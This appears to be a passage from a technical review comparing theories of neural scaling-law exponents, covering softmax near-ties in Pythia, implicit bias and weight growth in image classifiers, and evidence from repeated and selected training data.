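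They also trained a Pythia model with 160 million weights to match the final logits of a trained copy, using squared error so that the loss did not include the output softmax. If the output softmax had been the only obstacle, learning should have sped up greatly. The output logits did stop growing, but some attention logits kept growing and the loss still had a tail with an exponent of about 1/3. This is good evidence against the original explanation in terms of the output layer and supports the broader mechanism, though it comes from one small model.

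The data could still change the exponent, but only by changing how often the model's two highest logits are nearly tied. The first step assumes that near-ties are reasonably common, which Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore confirmed in Pythia. If the density of ties instead shrank like the k-th power of the gap between the two logits, the same steps would give an exponent of (k + 1)/(k + 3). That is 1/3 for k = 0, 1/2 for k = 1, and close to 1 when k is so large that near-ties almost never occur.

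### Growing weights in image classifiers

*Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri, 2026) also starts from the growth of the weights, in classifiers trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset. Implicit bias is the tendency of gradient descent to reach some solutions rather than others without an explicit penalty. With logistic loss (log loss for two classes), the weights keep growing after the classifier has separated its training data, and their direction slowly approaches the one with the largest margin.

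For a single-layer classifier with many inputs, the test error during training was similar to the calculated error of the best solution at each fixed weight size. The calculation gives two power laws. The error relative to that of a simple baseline rule falls like the weight size to the power −1/2, and the best weight size grows in proportion to the number of examples per input. Together, these give a relative error that falls like n^(-1/2). The baseline's own error also falls like n^(-1/2), so the actual error falls like 1/n, as classical theory predicts for data without noise.

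They found the same pair of power laws in three kinds of deep networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, measuring weight size with the norm of Bartlett and colleagues. Combined, the two laws reproduced the usual learning curve at the end of training. The single-layer classifier did not follow these laws when the loss was squared error.

This partly supplies the theory of how norms grow that norm-based bounds lack. For deep networks, however, the two exponents come from fits to trained models and vary with the training algorithm and regularisation. The method therefore expresses β in terms of two measured exponents but does not predict it from the dataset.

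### Separating the theories

Most of the theories can produce an exponent near 0.3, so a single learning curve isn't enough to distinguish between them. They differ more in what they predict will happen when the data change.

| Explanation | Different data | Repeated examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the data | β changes with d | no gain once the network fits its data | β changes only if d does |
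| Composition of functions | β changes with the harder part | no gain once the network fits its data | β changes only if the target's parts do |
| Spectrum, limited by data | β changes with b | no gain once the network fits its data | a steeper spectrum raises β |
| Spectrum, limited by training time | β changes with b | nearly as good as fresh data at first | a steeper spectrum raises β |
| Rare patterns | β changes with a | helps only with patterns that take several sightings | a shorter tail raises β |
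| Softmax | β stays at 1/3 if near-ties are common | nearly as good as fresh data at first | β stays at 1/3 unless near-ties become rare |

Bahri and colleagues found that merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader groups changed the error but had no visible effect on the exponent, while adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images affected the exponent strongly. The exponent seems to depend more on the inputs than on the labels, as the theories based on dimension and spectrum suggest. These classifiers trained for the equivalent of 200 passes over the full dataset, so they were limited by the amount of data rather than by training time. The softmax theory explains little about that situation.

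The evidence for language models is less clear. Exponents fitted with a floor range from 0.28 to 0.51 across studies, and Qin and colleagues' interval of 0.40 to 0.47 excludes 1/3. This counts against a universal value. The comparison is imperfect, because these studies measured tokens rather than τ, and learning-rate schedules differ between runs. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.28. But both model series that gave exponents close to 1/3 were trained on broad mixtures of text, so they don't show what happens to the exponent when the text changes substantially.

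Training repeatedly on the same text tests more directly whether language models are short of text or of training time. Liu argues that once a dataset is large and varied enough, the number of updates has to grow, not the amount of new text. Chai and Xiong's measurements largely support this for a few passes. At 20 tokens per weight, the loss after five passes was only about 0.01 nats per token higher than after an equally long run on fresh text, assuming four or five bytes per token. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, five times as much fresh text lowers the loss of a model with 1 billion weights by about 0.16 nats. By this rough estimate, repetition achieves more than 90% of the improvement that fresh text would give.

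At one token per weight, the difference is roughly 0.25 nats per token. Fresh text would have lowered the loss by about 0.48, so repetition achieves only about half that reduction. Qin and colleagues showed with their fits that the gains also run out.

In image experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues similarly found that repeating data did little harm until the network had nearly fitted its training set. Single-pass training at the usual ratio of tokens to weights thus seems to be limited mostly by the number of updates. This is evidence against theories in which β measures how much of the data's structure the sample has revealed. It does not show that softmax is the cause, because a power-law spectrum also slows gradient descent.

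Selection is the least tested of the three. In the theory of Zou and colleagues, removing redundant examples shortens the tail of rare patterns. They calculated, but did not measure, that raising a from 1.4 to 2 would raise β from 0.29 to 0.5, so that halving the loss would take 4 times as much data instead of 11. Sorscher and others obtained exponential curves on some tasks by pruning, which shows that selection can change the shape of a learning curve as well as its height. Under the softmax theory, selection could do this only by making near-ties rare, and even then the loss would fall no faster than about 1/τ.
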